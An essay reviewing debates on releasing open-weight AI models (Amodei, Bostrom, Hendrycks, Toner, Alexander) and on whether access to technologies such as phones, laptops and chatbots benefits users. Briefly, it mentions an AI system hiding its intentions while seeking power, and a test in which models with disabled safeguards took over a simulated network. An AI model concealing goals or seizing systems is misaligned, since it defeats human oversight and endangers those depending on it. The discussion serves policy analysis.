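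Voluntary rules don't solve this because, as Özcan and colleagues point out, one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous, and outsiders cannot verify whether either has followed its own framework. This is a strong reason to have independent evaluators apply the risk condition, but a weaker reason to publish everything, since a developer that publishes a dangerous model is trusting everyone who might download it.

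### Amodei's call for testing

Amodei (2026) set out his version of the conditional view on 27 July 2026 in *Our position on open-weights models*, where he writes that open-weight models "that don't have dangerous capabilities are a public good". He says they cost nothing beyond the computing power needed to run them and are valuable to businesses, developers and researchers. Economists call something a public good when one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can be kept from using it. Published weights fit that definition closely, including those of dangerous models, because nobody can keep criminals from using them.

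Amodei wants mandatory tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, to find out which are dangerous. In the statement on Anthropic's website, he says the tests should cover cyber risks, biological risks and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend). He welcomes industry proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities. He says that whether open models add to the risk, and whether developers can reduce it, "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance". He thinks new training methods might make open-weight models safer. He also says testing would have to be global to work, and that China might agree to it because biological weapons threaten it too.

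Governments can already do some of this. For NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published four days before Amodei's statement, British and American government institutes measured, among other things, how often the model could turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Amodei wants such tests applied to open and closed models alike, but the Trump administration has not done this. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, says the administration's new review of the most advanced models is supposed to be voluntary, and that open-weight models from American companies are reportedly exempt.

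Tests are a better guide than assumptions about open or closed models, but they don't show by themselves whether a model is too dangerous to release. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of a simulated company network in every run they completed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the institute's caveats, including that it had switched off the models' safeguards and that no human defenders were watching the network. Some people would say this result proves a dangerous capability, while others would want to see the models succeed against a staffed security team. Such tests also measure only danger, so they can't show whether a model meets the benefit condition.

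Someone also has to decide what happens when a model passes or fails an evaluation. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes giving AI companies antitrust protection to cooperate on security only if they publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once those models have passed independent risk evaluations. Amodei doesn't say what should happen to a model that fails.

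This omission makes Alexander's main criticism a good one. On Astral Codex Ten, he calls Amodei's statement "ambiguous" because the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, and Amodei doesn't say what should happen then. The expectation is plausible. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July estimate from the UK AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, so if the lag stays the same, an open-weight model could match its cyber capabilities between January and April 2027.

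Amodei can consistently oppose a ban on open-weight models as a category while wanting to block the release of particular models that fail a test. But if every leading model fails, blocking them all has nearly the same effect as banning open weights at the frontier. Older and weaker models would remain available. Unless developers find a way to publish a strong model without its dangerous abilities, however, "open-weight models without dangerous capabilities" will soon exclude the models that most of the argument is about.

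Alexander wouldn't restrict open weights yet, even though he expects criminals to use them. He predicts that early attacks will be damaging but survivable, and that governments will act quickly after the first one. He admits that AI could improve so fast that the first biological attack is a very large one. Another weakness of his plan is that a ban after the first attack would stop new releases but leave every model already published in circulation.

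## The view that some capabilities should not be spread

Amodei would use tests to decide which models are too dangerous to publish. Other writers have already identified particular capabilities, such as engineering a contagious virus, that they would keep from the public for as long as they can. They don't oppose wide access to most technology, but they think a few capabilities are so destructive that giving them to everyone would end in disaster even if nearly everyone used them well.

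### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and the rest shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks we have avoided one through luck, not care, and we cannot put a ball back.

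Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of nuclear weapons. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard could not have explained the danger to his colleagues without spreading the secret. If the government had banned nuclear physics, the physicists it shut out would have tried to guess why, and scientists abroad would have made the discovery themselves. The police could then have confiscated glass and batteries, but never all of them. Some people would have destroyed cities out of hatred, for ransom or to see what happened.

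This outcome depends on three assumptions about the world, which Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". States cannot watch people closely enough to stop every serious crime, and no global authority can reliably make states cooperate. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves this condition. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

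A technology can be a black ball even if it is hard to use, as long as one use does enough damage. Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive if it took five semi-skilled people a year to build one small nuclear bomb. But if the same team could spend that year making a germ that kills billions, one success would be enough to devastate civilization.

The argument shows that wide access is not always good on balance. Suppose a technology lets any small group kill millions, some groups want to do so, and nobody can stop them or limit the damage. Giving everyone that technology would then be a catastrophe, however much other users gained. Most people who think access is good by default can accept this, because they allow for exceptions.

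Bostrom only supposes that such a technology is possible. He calls his hypothesis an open question, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Some evidence supports the assumption about motives, since al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both sought nuclear and biological weapons. But the thought experiment doesn't show that any AI model is a black ball. That would require evidence of how much the model helps an attacker and how well other people could defend themselves.

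The example is also an awkward guide to release decisions, because secrecy fails in it. Bostrom's general remedy is to make states able to intercept anyone who starts preparing an attack. He imagines everyone wearing a device around the neck with cameras and microphones, and he doesn't claim the protection would be worth the risk of tyranny. For technologies harder to copy than the one in the example, he suggests milder measures. For example, a few closely monitored companies could offer DNA synthesis as a service, instead of anybody being able to buy a synthesis machine. An AI developer faces much the same choice between hosting a model and publishing its weights.

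### The unilateralist's curse

Even if every developer wants to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading, one of them may fail to recognise a dangerous model. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe what happens when any member of a group can take an action that affects everyone. The most optimistic member acts, whatever the group thinks on average. In 1859, for example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner, thought a few would do little harm and imported them. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

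Suppose that ten developers can each release a model that would do more harm than good. Each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe, in which case it publishes the weights, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 35%. The chance that at least one of them releases the model is therefore

1 − (1 − 0.1)^10 ≈ 65%.

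If each of N developers independently has a probability p of making the mistake, the chance that at least one of them makes it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. When p is 10%, the chance with 20 developers is 88%. This can happen even if every developer is careful and cares only about the common good.

The assumption that their mistakes are independent matters a great deal. Developers who run the same tests and read the same research will tend to make the same mistakes. If they were always right or wrong together, the chance of a release would fall back to 10%. Competition raises that chance, because it gives developers a reason to publish models they have doubts about.

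Bostrom and his co-authors propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should be less willing to act alone than their own judgement suggests. They could share their evidence, require a larger margin of safety before acting, or vote. With the figures above, a majority of the ten developers would wrongly approve the release about once in 7,000 times, again assuming that their mistakes are independent. Biologists decided jointly in this way in the 1970s, when they paused research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until a conference had agreed on guidelines.

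Giving every developer a veto would create the opposite problem. If each of ten developers independently had a 10% chance of wrongly judging a harmless model dangerous, there would be a 65% chance that at least one of them blocked it.

Bostrom and colleagues admit that history may not support their principle. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, even though most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply posted on an internet forum, builds on this admission. Bostrom and his co-authors answer that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than their failures, and that earlier societies may have discouraged dissent so strongly that the curse partly offset this pressure.

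The objection is a good argument against conformity as a general rule for science, where people can usually abandon a bad idea. It is a much weaker argument against caution about publishing the weights of a model that might help someone start an epidemic, because the developer cannot undo the release.

### Treating AI like fissile material

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue for non-proliferation in AI, which means keeping dangerous capabilities away from terrorists and small hostile states. They think great powers can deter each other with threats, but terrorists are less predictable, so governments have to limit what terrorists can do.

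Their rule would restrict only some AI capabilities. They would spread a technology widely if it favours defenders, and limit it if it favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe. If it favours attackers but the harm stays local, they consider the right policy debatable. They count engineered pathogens and attacks on power and water systems as catastrophic risks that favour attackers, but whether attackers have the advantage in these areas is disputed.

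Hendrycks and his co-authors propose controls on chips, model weights and hosted services. Governments would license sales of the most advanced chips, record where the chips are and inspect data centres. Chips could report their own location and stop working if someone smuggled them abroad. Developers would protect their weights from terrorists and from employees who might leak them. They don't expect developers to keep out a superpower's spies, since trying could take years and would drive away the foreign researchers that developers depend on. Developers would offer tiered access to hosted models, with identity checks for researchers such as virologists.

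Publishing the weights would undo the last two controls. The paper therefore suggests an international agreement not to release the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist. A hospital could still download a model to summarise patients' notes if the model lacked this ability.

It is hard to decide when a model has crossed that line. Hendrycks and his co-authors report that by early 2025 some models without biological safeguards scored higher than experts on many virology tests. If governments used those tests to define the line, open-weight models may well have crossed it since. But answering questions about viruses is easier than growing them, so a sensible line would depend on how much a model helps people complete the laboratory work.

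Every country with a capable developer would also have to take part, including China. The authors think China might, because terrorists threaten both it and the United States. They point out that the United States helped secure Russia's nuclear and chemical materials after the Soviet Union collapsed. In Brookings' essay collection *AI risks from non-state actors*, American and Chinese experts discuss whether their governments could coordinate against the misuse of AI by terrorist groups.

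### Why restriction mostly buys time

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner agrees that AI could help terrorists carry out catastrophic attacks and that society isn't ready to prevent them. She rejects long-term non-proliferation because a capability becomes much cheaper to reproduce once somebody has achieved it. She writes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster today can often run on a laptop with a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. Governments can keep track of the companies training the best models, because the rising cost of training means that few can do it, but a terrorist needs only a model good enough to help him make smallpox.

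Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept falling. At first, inspectors could watch large stockpiles and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. Enforcement would become more intrusive and less effective every year.

Nuclear non-proliferation has required decades of diplomacy, an international inspectorate and even military confrontation, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. It was at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is a physical bottleneck. Advanced chips are physical too, so controls on them can slow down anyone trying to train a frontier model, but they do little to stop people from running a small model that is already published.

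Toner thinks Hendrycks and his co-authors want to stop the spread indefinitely. The April 2025 version of their strategy is closer to her view. In it, they write that non-proliferation is "not a permanent solution" but gives governments time to prepare, and Toner supports "limited, targeted" efforts to delay the spread of a capability. They still disagree about how much surveillance and control the extra time is worth, but neither argument supports publishing everything immediately.

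### Adaptation buffers and the open-weight lag

Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between knowing that a dangerous capability is coming and the capability becoming widely available. During that time, governments and companies can prepare for attackers who will soon have it. They might screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile masks, build the capacity to make vaccines quickly and help power companies strengthen their computer systems. Many of these defences don't use AI. The buffer becomes longer if researchers forecast the capability earlier or developers delay its spread.

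The gap between closed and open-weight models gives a rough estimate of the buffer's length without a forecast. In May 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI found that since January the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months on its general capability index. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. The UK AI Security Institute similarly estimates a gap of four to seven months for cyber tasks.

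The lag varies with the task and the method of measurement. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public and private tests and suggests that public benchmarks may understate the lag by almost a factor of two. If that were true of Epoch's index, the real lag would be seven or eight months.

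These figures also measure the wait for the weights, which may be shorter than the wait for practical access. The largest models are so expensive to run that a lone attacker may have to wait for a smaller one or rent computing power.

Even eight months is short for the work Toner has in mind. Suppose, in an invented example, that a country needs 18 months to update its hospitals' software. If researchers forecast a new hacking ability a year before it appears, and an open-weight model matches it four months after it appears, the hospitals have 16 months. Delaying the release of the weights by two months would give them enough time. Without the forecast, they would have only four months, and the delay would have to be 14 months. So a short delay can help a lot when people have warning and use it, but even a long one achieves little if nobody updates the software.

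Toner acknowledges that her plan may fail. AI may advance so quickly that several new dangers appear at once, or someone may find a technique that suddenly makes an already published model much better at hacking. She is also less hopeful that adaptation would protect people from AI systems that escape human control.

### Resilience as an alternative

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), prefer resilience to restriction. Resilience works against attackers whatever model they use, including one that leaked or came from a country outside any agreement. A hospital with good backups can recover from an attack whether the attacker used an open-weight model, a hosted one or no AI at all.

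This becomes more important as dangerous models get smaller. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* concludes that an approach modelled on nuclear non-proliferation is no longer enough once capable models run on local hardware, where nobody can monitor their use.

Resilience is weakest against the dangers Bostrom describes. No amount of preparation would protect a city from a nuclear bomb that anyone could build in a kitchen. Masks, clean air and vaccines all help against an engineered virus, but it could spread faster than people can make a vaccine. Hendrycks and colleagues add that some infrastructure runs on software that its owners cannot update for years, sometimes because the company that wrote it no longer exists.

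Governments can restrict AI capabilities and also build resilience to them. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) recommends adaptation as a "crucial complement" to controls on what AI systems can do. The choice is harder when a capability is likely to spread before the defences are ready, because relying on resilience alone means accepting the damage in the meantime.

### When waiting for the first damage works

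Alexander argues on Astral Codex Ten that people who want restrictions should wait for the first serious attack before campaigning, mainly because of how he thinks politics works. He thinks the public resents making sacrifices to prevent a disaster but demands action, often too much, once one has begun, and he gives 9/11, COVID and the attack on Hugging Face as examples. On this view, people who campaign now will use up their influence and lose, but if they wait, governments will impose restrictions without being pushed.

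He bases his prediction that early attacks will be survivable partly on past attacks. The median number of deaths in Wikipedia's list of biological attacks by non-state groups is zero. He also argues that AI will make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so someone who would have killed one person by mailing anthrax might kill two, and the government would then step in. He makes an exception for an AI system trying to take power, because a clever adversary would hide its intentions until it was ready to win.

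Waiting works only if small, visible harms come before large ones, people recognise that AI contributed to them, and governments respond effectively before the next large one. Hacking comes closest to meeting these conditions. Criminals already attack computers every day, so people would probably notice a rise in successful attacks, and most victims would lose money or data rather than their lives. But Hendrycks and his co-authors warn that AI may make attacks harder to trace, and that hackers could destroy electrical transformers that take years to replace. The first such attack on a power grid might therefore cause large-scale harm.

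Biological attacks fit the theory less well. The median death toll is zero, but the worry is about the worst attack. Because attacks are rare, they are also a poor source of warnings. Going from twice as effective to a thousand times as effective takes about nine doublings, or three years if each doubling takes four months. If attacks occur at random, the chance of seeing no attack in that time, and so no warning, is e^(−3r), where r is the average number of attacks a year. That chance is about 5% with one attack a year and about 55% with one every five years.

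Alexander acknowledges this danger. He replies that AI will probably make biological attacks more frequent as well as more deadly, and that hacking alone will be enough to alarm governments. The second reply has some force, because one general-purpose model may help with both hacking and biological attacks. A ban prompted by hacking would therefore also stop the release of new models that could help make a virus, though it would come too late for those already published.

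His examples are also better evidence that governments react than that they react in time. Many governments imposed drastic measures against COVID, but only after the virus had begun to spread around the world. Bostrom points out that international agreement can take decades even when everyone recognises the danger, as with nuclear weapons. One country can ban a model quickly, but its citizens remain exposed to epidemics that start in countries without a ban.

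Waiting for evidence of harm before restricting access is a defensible risk for most kinds of hacking, especially if developers delay the release of new capabilities while defenders prepare. It is a bad risk for contagious pathogens, because the first successful attack could also be the largest. If a model would let many more people make such a pathogen, its developer should withhold the weights before anyone is harmed.

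## Whether people who are given access benefit from it

Most uses of AI, such as getting help with homework or a business plan, pose little risk to other people. For these uses, whether wider access does good depends mainly on the benefit condition, which is that people who get the tool end up better off.

People who take up a new tool are often richer or more skilled than those who don't, and might have done better anyway, so comparing users with non-users can't show whether the tool helped. Researchers can avoid this problem in two ways. In a randomised trial, they choose at random who gets the tool. In a natural experiment, they use a chance difference in when places get the tool, such as a phone company reaching one district a year before the next, and compare how much each district changed over the same period.

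### Phones on the Kerala coast

Sardine fishers in northern Kerala, India, used to sell nearly all their fish at the closest beach. They couldn't keep fish overnight, the markets closed at about eight in the morning, and they didn't know prices at other markets while at sea. On 14 January 1997, 11 fishers at Badagara found no buyers and dumped their catch in the sea, while 27 buyers at two markets within 15 kilometres were about to go home without fish.

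In *The Digital Provide*, Jensen (2007) measured what happened when mobile phones arrived on a fishing coast. His team surveyed 300 fishing units (a boat, or a few boats working together) from 15 beach markets every Tuesday from September 1996 to May 2001. Coverage reached one part of the coast in January 1997, the next in July 1998 and the last in May 2000, so he could compare places that had just gained phones with places that still lacked them or already had them.

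Before phones, all the fishers sold their catch near home. Once a region had coverage, 30 to 40% of its fishers sold somewhere else on a typical day. Prices at different beaches moved much closer together, with their standard deviation falling from 60–70% of the average price to 15% or less. The share of boats that couldn't sell their fish fell from 5–8% to zero. Regions without coverage changed little until they got it too.

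Average profits rose by 133 rupees a day, or about 9%. This estimate is much less certain than the ones for prices and waste, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 15 to 250 rupees. Shoppers paid about 4% less for sardines, though the saving was tiny relative to their total spending.

Profits also rose for boats without phones, by 97 rupees a day compared with 184 for boats with phones. This gain came entirely from other people's access, because phone owners took their fish elsewhere on days with a large local catch and no longer flooded the home market. A fisher with a phone would probably have gained a similar amount without buying one, so the difference of 87 rupees is a better estimate of what a fisher gained by owning a phone. Even that is probably too high, since owners tended to have larger boats and more fish to sell.

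Srinivasan and Burrell (2015), in *On the Importance of Price Information to Fishers and to Economists*, went back to the region in 2012 and interviewed 80 people in the fishing trade. They found no reason to reject Jensen's conclusion that phones made the markets more efficient, but also found that many fishers had little use for prices from other beaches.

The largest boats, with crews of 45 to 50, borrowed from investors at several landing sites. Each investor had the right to auction the catch at his own site, so the owners could sell at whichever of those sites had the best price. A smaller boat usually had a single investor and caught 400 to 500 kilograms, which was seldom enough to make a longer trip worthwhile. The owner of one such boat had sold elsewhere only five or six times in the past year, and only because he had been fishing there.

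Credit could also stop a fisher from using what he learned. Financiers on this coast used to lend money to boat owners and then buy their fish at prices the financiers set. A fisher who has to sell to his creditor gains little from finding a better price by phone. Before phones arrived, fishers' cooperatives and unions had weakened that system by offering their own loans and auctions. Jensen reported that no such ties restricted sales during his study. Srinivasan and Burrell found some, along with collusion among buyers, but they were there more than a decade after he finished collecting data.

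Jensen's result is still good evidence that a cheap, general-purpose tool can make poor people better off, but it is weaker evidence that the same tool will do so elsewhere. Srinivasan and Burrell say his study helped inspire price-information services around the world, and some of those services will operate in places that lack perishable goods, many nearby markets, or sellers who are free to choose among them.

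### Laptops in rural Peru

One Laptop per Child, a project that began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, designed a cheap, sturdy laptop for children in poor countries. Peru, its largest customer, distributed 902,000 of them. Governments paid about $200 per laptop, which implies that Peru spent around $180 million.

Cristia, Ibarraran and colleagues (2017), in *Technology and child development*, studied 318 rural primary schools, some of which were chosen by lottery to receive the laptops. After 15 months, the schools in the programme had 1.18 computers per pupil, up from 0.12, and children used computers much more at school and at home. The researchers found no evidence of an effect on mathematics or language test scores, and only inconclusive signs of better general reasoning.

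Fifteen months may be too short for teachers to learn to use a new tool. *Laptops in the Long-Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2024) reports a longer trial that followed 531 other schools until 2019. The government had assigned 296 to receive laptops and 235 to go without. Second-grade test scores did not improve over the following years. The results rule out, with 95% confidence, an average gain of more than 0.05 standard deviations in mathematics or 0.03 in reading. A gain of 0.05 would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 52nd percentile.

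The first version of the paper also reported that fewer pupils in the laptop schools finished primary school on time, but warned that this could be chance because the study tested many outcomes. The next version, *Laptops in the Long Run* (2025), reported no significant effect on whether pupils completed primary or secondary school or enrolled at university. It still found some evidence that pupils moved up a grade slightly less often. Overall, the trial provides stronger evidence that the laptops had no academic benefit than that they did harm.

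Part of the reason is that teachers hardly used the laptops. In 2013 the researchers surveyed 140 of the schools. Teachers in the programme were supposed to get 40 hours of training, and many got some, but they were no better with the laptops than other teachers and used computers in class only a little more. The children took the laptops home and became good at operating them, but did not get better at using the internet, since the laptops had no connection to it.

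Cueto and his co-authors cite another study of Peruvian schools, which found that test scores rose by 0.06 to 0.11 standard deviations in the five years after a school got internet access. The connections were not assigned at random, so this evidence is weaker, but it suggests that some technology helps these schools if they have time to adapt. In a 2026 summary of their trial, *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru*, Cueto and colleagues write that the main challenge is often "not availability but effective use".

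### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and spread from college to college until September 2006, when anyone could join. In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) combined the dates it reached 775 colleges with 17 rounds of a national survey of students' health. They compared the change in mental health at colleges that had just got Facebook with the change at colleges that had not.

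"Social Media and Mental Health" found that Facebook's arrival made students' mental health worse by 0.085 standard deviations. By the paper's estimate, that is equivalent to depression rising from 25% of students to 27%, and is about a fifth of the usual effect of losing a job. More students also said that poor mental health was hurting their academic work. The effect was larger for students who lived off campus, had less money or did not belong to a fraternity or sorority. The paper suggests that Facebook led these students to compare their own social lives unfavourably with other people's.

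The students reported their own symptoms, and Facebook in 2004 had few of its later features. Braghieri and his co-authors also stress that they did not measure all of Facebook's effects, and that its benefits, such as easier contact with distant friends, might outweigh the harm. The study shows that a popular tool can harm the people who have it, even though nobody forces them to use it, but it doesn't show that students would have been better off without Facebook.

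### Business advice for Kenyan entrepreneurs

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment with 640 small business owners in Kenya. The researchers randomly gave some of them access to an AI business assistant, then tracked revenues and profits for five months. The assistant ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI launched in 2023 and current systems have far surpassed.

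Otis and colleagues detected no average effect from the assistant. Owners whose businesses were already doing well gained just over 15% from it, while owners whose businesses were doing badly did about 8% worse with it. The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they picked different suggestions and carried them out differently.

Splitting the sample makes these percentages less certain than they look. The number of owners behind the final results is also unclear. According to a later article by the HBS AI Institute, a research centre at Harvard Business School, the team followed "over 300" owners, about half the number in the working paper.

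If the split is real, the condition that people benefit is ambiguous, because total earnings can rise without most people gaining. Suppose, with invented figures, that a strong business earns $200 a month and a weak one earns $50. The strong business gains 15%, or $30, and the weak one loses 8%, or $4. Together they earn $26 more, but one of the two owners is worse off. This should especially worry anyone who wants wider access for the sake of equality, because the same free tool widened the gap between rich and poor.

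The split also matters for deciding whether to extend access further. The first people to adopt a tool are often those who can do the most with it, as in Kerala, where fishermen with the largest boats bought phones first. If so, a survey of early users will overstate what later users would gain.

The Kenyan result may not hold for today's models. A better assistant should give fewer bad suggestions, and it might gather enough information about a business to avoid unsuitable ones. But the owner still has to judge whether a new product will sell in her street, and a better model probably wouldn't make strong and weak owners equally good at that.

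*Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (2026) examines new product launches after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. More people launched products on their own, but much of the increase came from projects that their founders soon dropped. Teams kept their lead in quality, and AI helped them improve further. Founders who dropped a project may have learned, without losing much, that an idea doesn't work, so a failed project isn't necessarily a loss to them. Still, counting new businesses would overstate the benefit.

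The other study, *Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI* (2026), tested Vantage, a tool students used to practise business skills. Students who practised with it scored 67.6% on their final business plans, against 60.5% for those who did not. Only 52 students were in this comparison, 16 of them without the tool, so the true difference could plausibly be anything from almost nothing to about 14 percentage points. The comparison excludes five of the nine sites because four had no control group and one recorded no scores. Better plans are also only weak evidence that students would go on to build profitable businesses.

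### Pupils who practise with a chatbot

The clearest evidence that help can get in the way of learning comes from *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025), which reports a trial with nearly a thousand high-school pupils in Turkey. The pupils reviewed a mathematics topic with their teacher, practised problems, and then sat an exam without any help. During practice, one group had only their books and notes, a second could also use a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, and a third used a version designed for teaching. The teaching version had the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes, and was instructed to give hints rather than answers.

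Pupils who used the plain chatbot scored 48% higher on the practice problems than pupils who had no AI, but 17% lower in the exam. Many had just asked it for the answers. Pupils who used the teaching version scored 127% higher in practice and did about as well in the exam as pupils without AI.

The safeguards therefore prevented most of the harm but produced no detectable gain in learning. A school that looked only at the practice scores would have judged both chatbots very successful.

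Pupils will have AI when they leave school, and if an adult only needs a correct answer and the tool is reliable, only her performance with the tool matters. Testing without AI makes more sense in school mathematics, because each topic depends on earlier ones and a pupil who can't solve a problem is less likely to notice when the chatbot gets it wrong. GPT-4 often got these problems wrong. Newer models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, which removes one source of harm but makes copying the answers more tempting.

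A trial in Nigeria had a better result. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, a 2025 World Bank paper by De Simone and colleagues, describes a six-week after-school programme in which secondary-school pupils practised English with Microsoft Copilot, which also ran on GPT-4. Teachers guided the sessions. Pupils chosen by lot for the programme scored 0.23 standard deviations higher in English than those not chosen, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. Girls gained more than boys, and pupils who started with better marks gained more than those who started with worse ones.

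The comparison group got no extra lessons, so the trial measures the combined effect of a chatbot, a teacher, a computer room and several more hours of English. Cueto and his colleagues observe that when technology has improved learning in developing countries, it has often been through after-school programmes like this one, which add teaching time. An education ministry can still use the result to judge whether the whole programme is worth paying for, but it is weak evidence of how much a pupil would gain from the same chatbot at home, with no teacher and no timetable.

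### Medical advice for the public

Many people expect medical advice to be one of the main benefits of wide access to chatbots, especially for those who live far from a doctor. Bean and colleagues tested this in *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions* (2025). They gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and what to do, such as calling an ambulance or treating the problem at home. They randomly assigned some participants to use one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all released in 2024) and the rest to use whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

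The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when the researchers gave them the descriptions directly. People who used the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and were no better than the control group at either task. Some left out important symptoms when they described the problem. Others got a mixture of good and bad suggestions and did not know which to believe.

The Kenyan shopkeepers had the same problem, but here a bad choice can kill. A model's score on a medical exam is therefore poor evidence of what the public will gain from it. A developer could raise the 94.9% to 100% without helping a user who forgets to mention her stiff neck. A model that asked about it might help her a great deal, and some newer models are better at asking questions. Only a new trial can show whether ordinary users now make better decisions with them.

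These participants could search the internet in their own language and, in real life, call a doctor for free. The trial shows that the chatbots of 2024 added nothing to that. Someone with no doctor and no useful search results in her language might gain more from the same chatbot, or its mistakes might put her in greater danger because nobody would correct them.

### Machine translation on Wikipedia

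Wikipedia has separate editions in hundreds of languages, and volunteers write and edit each one. *The AI Democratization Paradox*, published in *Management Science*, examines what happened when volunteers on more than 100 of these editions got a tool that drafts translations of articles. The tool used neural machine translation, an older and narrower kind of AI than a modern chatbot.

With the translation tool, editors produced many more articles, with no loss of quality or readers. They also used it to fill gaps that mattered to them, translating biographies of women at twice the expected rate. But well-resourced editions gained three to four times as much as middle-sized ones, and the tool helped less in the areas with the greatest need.

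Wider access met the benefit condition here but still increased inequality, even though no one had to lose. Someone has to check and correct a machine's draft before readers can rely on it, so a language with few volunteers can't use many drafts, however easy they are to produce. People who want access because it helps users will count this as a success, but those who want it because it closes gaps will not, unless somebody also recruits editors for the smaller languages.

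AI tools are unavailable in many languages. In *The False Promise of AI Democratization*, the computer scientist Ricardo Baeza-Yates (2024) pointed out that ChatGPT at the time claimed to support more than 50 of the roughly 7,000 languages in use. He did not expect any company to cover them all, but he objected to companies speaking of AI for everyone as if giving it away were enough.

### What turns access into benefit

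The evidence is mixed on whether AI helps skilled people and hurts everyone else, as the results from Kenya might suggest. Otis and colleagues contrast their experiment with earlier studies in which generative AI improved performance on well-defined writing tasks. Someone who needs a polite letter to a landlord can use the chatbot's draft almost as it stands, and a weak writer may gain more than a strong one. But a shop owner who asks how to save her business gets several ideas and still has to choose among them, which is the hardest part. Skill matters most in cases like hers, where all the answers sound reasonable.

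*Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026), a review of research on individual entrepreneurs, also treats expertise and the way people use AI as conditions that affect whether it helps or harms them. Designers partly control how people use a tool. The clearest evidence is the Turkish trial, where both chatbots ran on the same model but only one damaged exam results.

But that design worked by withholding answers that many pupils wanted, and a pupil with a phone could get them in seconds from an ordinary chatbot. The more widely available unrestricted models are, the harder it is for a school to rely on a restricted one. Teachers therefore need some work that pupils do without AI, such as exams in class, if they want to know what the pupils have learned. Adults have many good reasons to want a quick answer, so this doesn't justify keeping ordinary chatbots from them.

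Complementary resources explain even more of the results. A fisher needed a buyer he was free to sell to, a Peruvian pupil needed a teacher who used the laptop, and a Wikipedia edition needed volunteers. These are usually harder to supply than the technology, because they cost money every year and nobody can copy them. A government with a fixed budget may therefore do more good by giving half the schools a chatbot and trained teachers than by giving every school only a chatbot. The Nigerian programme is consistent with this, but only a trial comparing the two policies directly could establish it.

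Access is often necessary for a benefit but not enough to produce one. Without mobile coverage, a fisher at sea could not have found out where the buyers were, however much credit or organisation was available. But a developer or minister who only counts how many people have a tool doesn't learn whether they benefit from it.

### Whether choosing a tool shows that it helps

Defenders of wide access can reply that trials are the wrong way to measure benefit. Hundreds of millions of adults choose to use chatbots, and many pay for them. They know their own needs better than a researcher does, and they would stop if they weren't benefiting.

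The reply has a good point that trials leave out some benefits. A shopkeeper might be glad of an assistant that saves her two hours a week even if her profits stay the same. Many people in the Kerala fish trade told Srinivasan and Burrell that their phones helped them keep up relationships and get help in an emergency, which a study of prices and profits would miss. Jensen also treats fishers' willingness to pay for phones as a sign that the phones benefited them.

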